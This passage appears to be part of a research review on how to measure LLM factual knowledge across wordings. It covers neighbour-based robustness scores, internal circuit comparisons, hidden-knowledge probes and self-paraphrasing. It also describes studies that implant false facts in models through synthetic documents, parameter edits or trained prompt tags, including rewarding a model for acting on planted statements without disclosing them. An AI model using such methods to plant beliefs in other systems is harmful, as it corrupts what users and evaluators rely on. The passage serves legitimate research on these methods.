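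Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts with an average of about 7.8 neighbours each. For each of four models, they selected the facts it answered correctly in all or almost all of 30 attempts. They then added misleading material, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers each model lost when the misleading material came from other agents, for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest.

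| Model | High-scoring facts | Low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

In a pilot, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 33.8% on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. That drop is far larger than those in the table, so the pilot presumably used much stronger interference. Even so, repeating one wording many times is clearly a poor way to predict how an answer will hold up in a different context.

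The score predicts resistance to misleading text, but it's less convincing as a definition of knowledge. The neighbours are separate facts, and someone can know that Berlin is the capital of Germany without knowing which river runs through the city. The score may also partly reflect fame, because training data probably contains more about every aspect of a famous subject. Xu and colleagues describe it as a practical stand-in that they haven't compared with human judgements of understanding. To apply it to wording gaps, a tester would have to check whether a model still answers questions about high-scoring facts correctly after ordinary rewording.

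### Evidence from inside the model

If a model retrieves a fact differently depending on the wording, the difference might be visible in its calculations. Ul Islam and colleagues looked for such a difference in four Qwen models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, using their short questions and five-part requests. For each model, they chose 30 facts that it got right in both forms and 30 that it got right in only one.

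Researchers switched off the model's components one at a time by setting each one's output to zero, and measured how much the correct token's score fell. They then found a small set of components that could restore at least 90% of that score. The sets for the short and long forms shared 31.6% of their combined components when both answers were right, compared with 27.2% when only one was right.

A simple statistical model used six such similarity measures to predict whether both answers were right. Its accuracy is 78% in the paper's summary but 76% in the detailed results. Guessing would score 50%, so the measures do help predict correctness, but with only 240 facts the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

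A correlation like this doesn't show that different processing caused the wrong answer. A right and a wrong answer often share fewer words than two right answers do, and producing different words may itself involve different components. The analysis also leaves out facts the model got wrong in both forms, so it can't separate facts the model has stored but never produces from facts it lacks. A stronger test would copy the model's internal activity from the short question it answered correctly into its processing of the long one it got wrong. If the model then answered correctly, the difference in processing would be a cause of the error.

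Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for facts a model has but doesn't produce. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which it scores the right answer higher. If a model scores Berlin above Munich but below Bonn, its knowledge of Germany's capital is 50%. Their definition averages this share over all paraphrases of the question, but they tested only one wording because each question already required 1,000 sampled answers.

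"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the classifier's scores. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

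A model may therefore have a fact stored even if it fails under every wording, and any-wording accuracy would miss it. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. When the model hadn't produced the right answer, the researchers added it from a database, so it was the only candidate the model hadn't written. The classifier could in principle have detected that difference.

### Letting the model reword the question

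Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover hidden facts by having a model write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. The paraphrases add no outside information, so any gain in accuracy must come from information the model already had.

They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, gives the share of attempted answers that were right.

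| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
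| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that the method improved six of the seven models, because their share of right answers rose. But GPT-3.5 mostly just started answering questions it had declined before. It gained 3.1 points in right answers and 28.7 points in wrong ones, so only about a tenth of its additional answers were right. The other five improved models also declined less often, and four of them gained many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-4o, the seventh model, declined more often and lost right answers.

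GPT-4.1 provides the best evidence of recovered facts, since its right answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers hardly changed. A gain that small could be due to chance, or to the extra tokens rather than the paraphrases. A researcher could test this by requiring the model to answer every time and comparing paraphrasing with a placebo, such as copying out the original question several times.

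### Facts that researchers put into a model

People outside the developer usually can't tell whether a model saw an ordinary benchmark's facts in training, or in what form. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the fact themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) added 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F.

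The study compared three methods. The first stated the fact in the prompt, and the second edited the model's parameters directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

Testing with a false fact largely rules out lucky guesses, because an unmodified model has little reason to give a false answer such as 450°F. For recent events, however, the unmodified model often gave the false version anyway because it sounded plausible. A tester therefore has to ask the model the same questions before adding the fact.

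Slocum and colleagues asked about each fact directly, then gave the model related tasks that didn't mention it. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. After training on the documents, the model usually used the false fact in all these settings, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge. Direct editing often changed one aspect of the fact and left the others unchanged. Putting the fact in the prompt affected how the model did the tasks, but the model often dropped the fact when challenged.

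The gravity example shows why one question isn't enough. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. The model had evidently kept the true law as well, and the form of the question influenced which one it used. Something similar may happen with ordinary facts that have a popular wrong answer, such as Toronto for the capital of Canada.

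A false fact also spread to more settings when the model learned it from varied documents than from paraphrases of a single description. Xu and colleagues found a related weakness when they taught 100 true facts to Qwen2.5-32B, which had previously got them wrong. Training on rewordings of each fact gave 92.4% accuracy on plain questions but only 30.9% when the prompt contained misleading text. Training the model to keep the same answer across different contexts raised accuracy with misleading text to 60.6%. The model had clearly learned the facts both times, so this is better evidence of failed retrieval than an ordinary benchmark can provide, although adding misleading text changes more than the wording.

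To avoid training a model separately for each fact, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the statement without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the belief rate rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. The model backed down more often when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact.

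Because the statement is in the prompt, this experiment tests how a model uses what it reads, not what it recalls. It also shows the limits of judging from responses alone. In a further round of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the statement without mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust, so they also checked how strongly the model's middle layers pointed to words such as "false" and "wrong". This signal was strong for false statements in the original model, but in the trained model it was about as weak for false statements as for true ones.

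A similar design could test wording directly. A researcher could invent towns, give each a mayor with a randomly chosen name, and train one copy of a model on documents that always phrase the fact the same way. A second copy would train on the same number of documents, but with many phrasings. If the first copy names the mayor when the question uses the familiar phrasing but fails on new ones, the failures can't be due to not having learned the name, because the model couldn't have guessed a random name.
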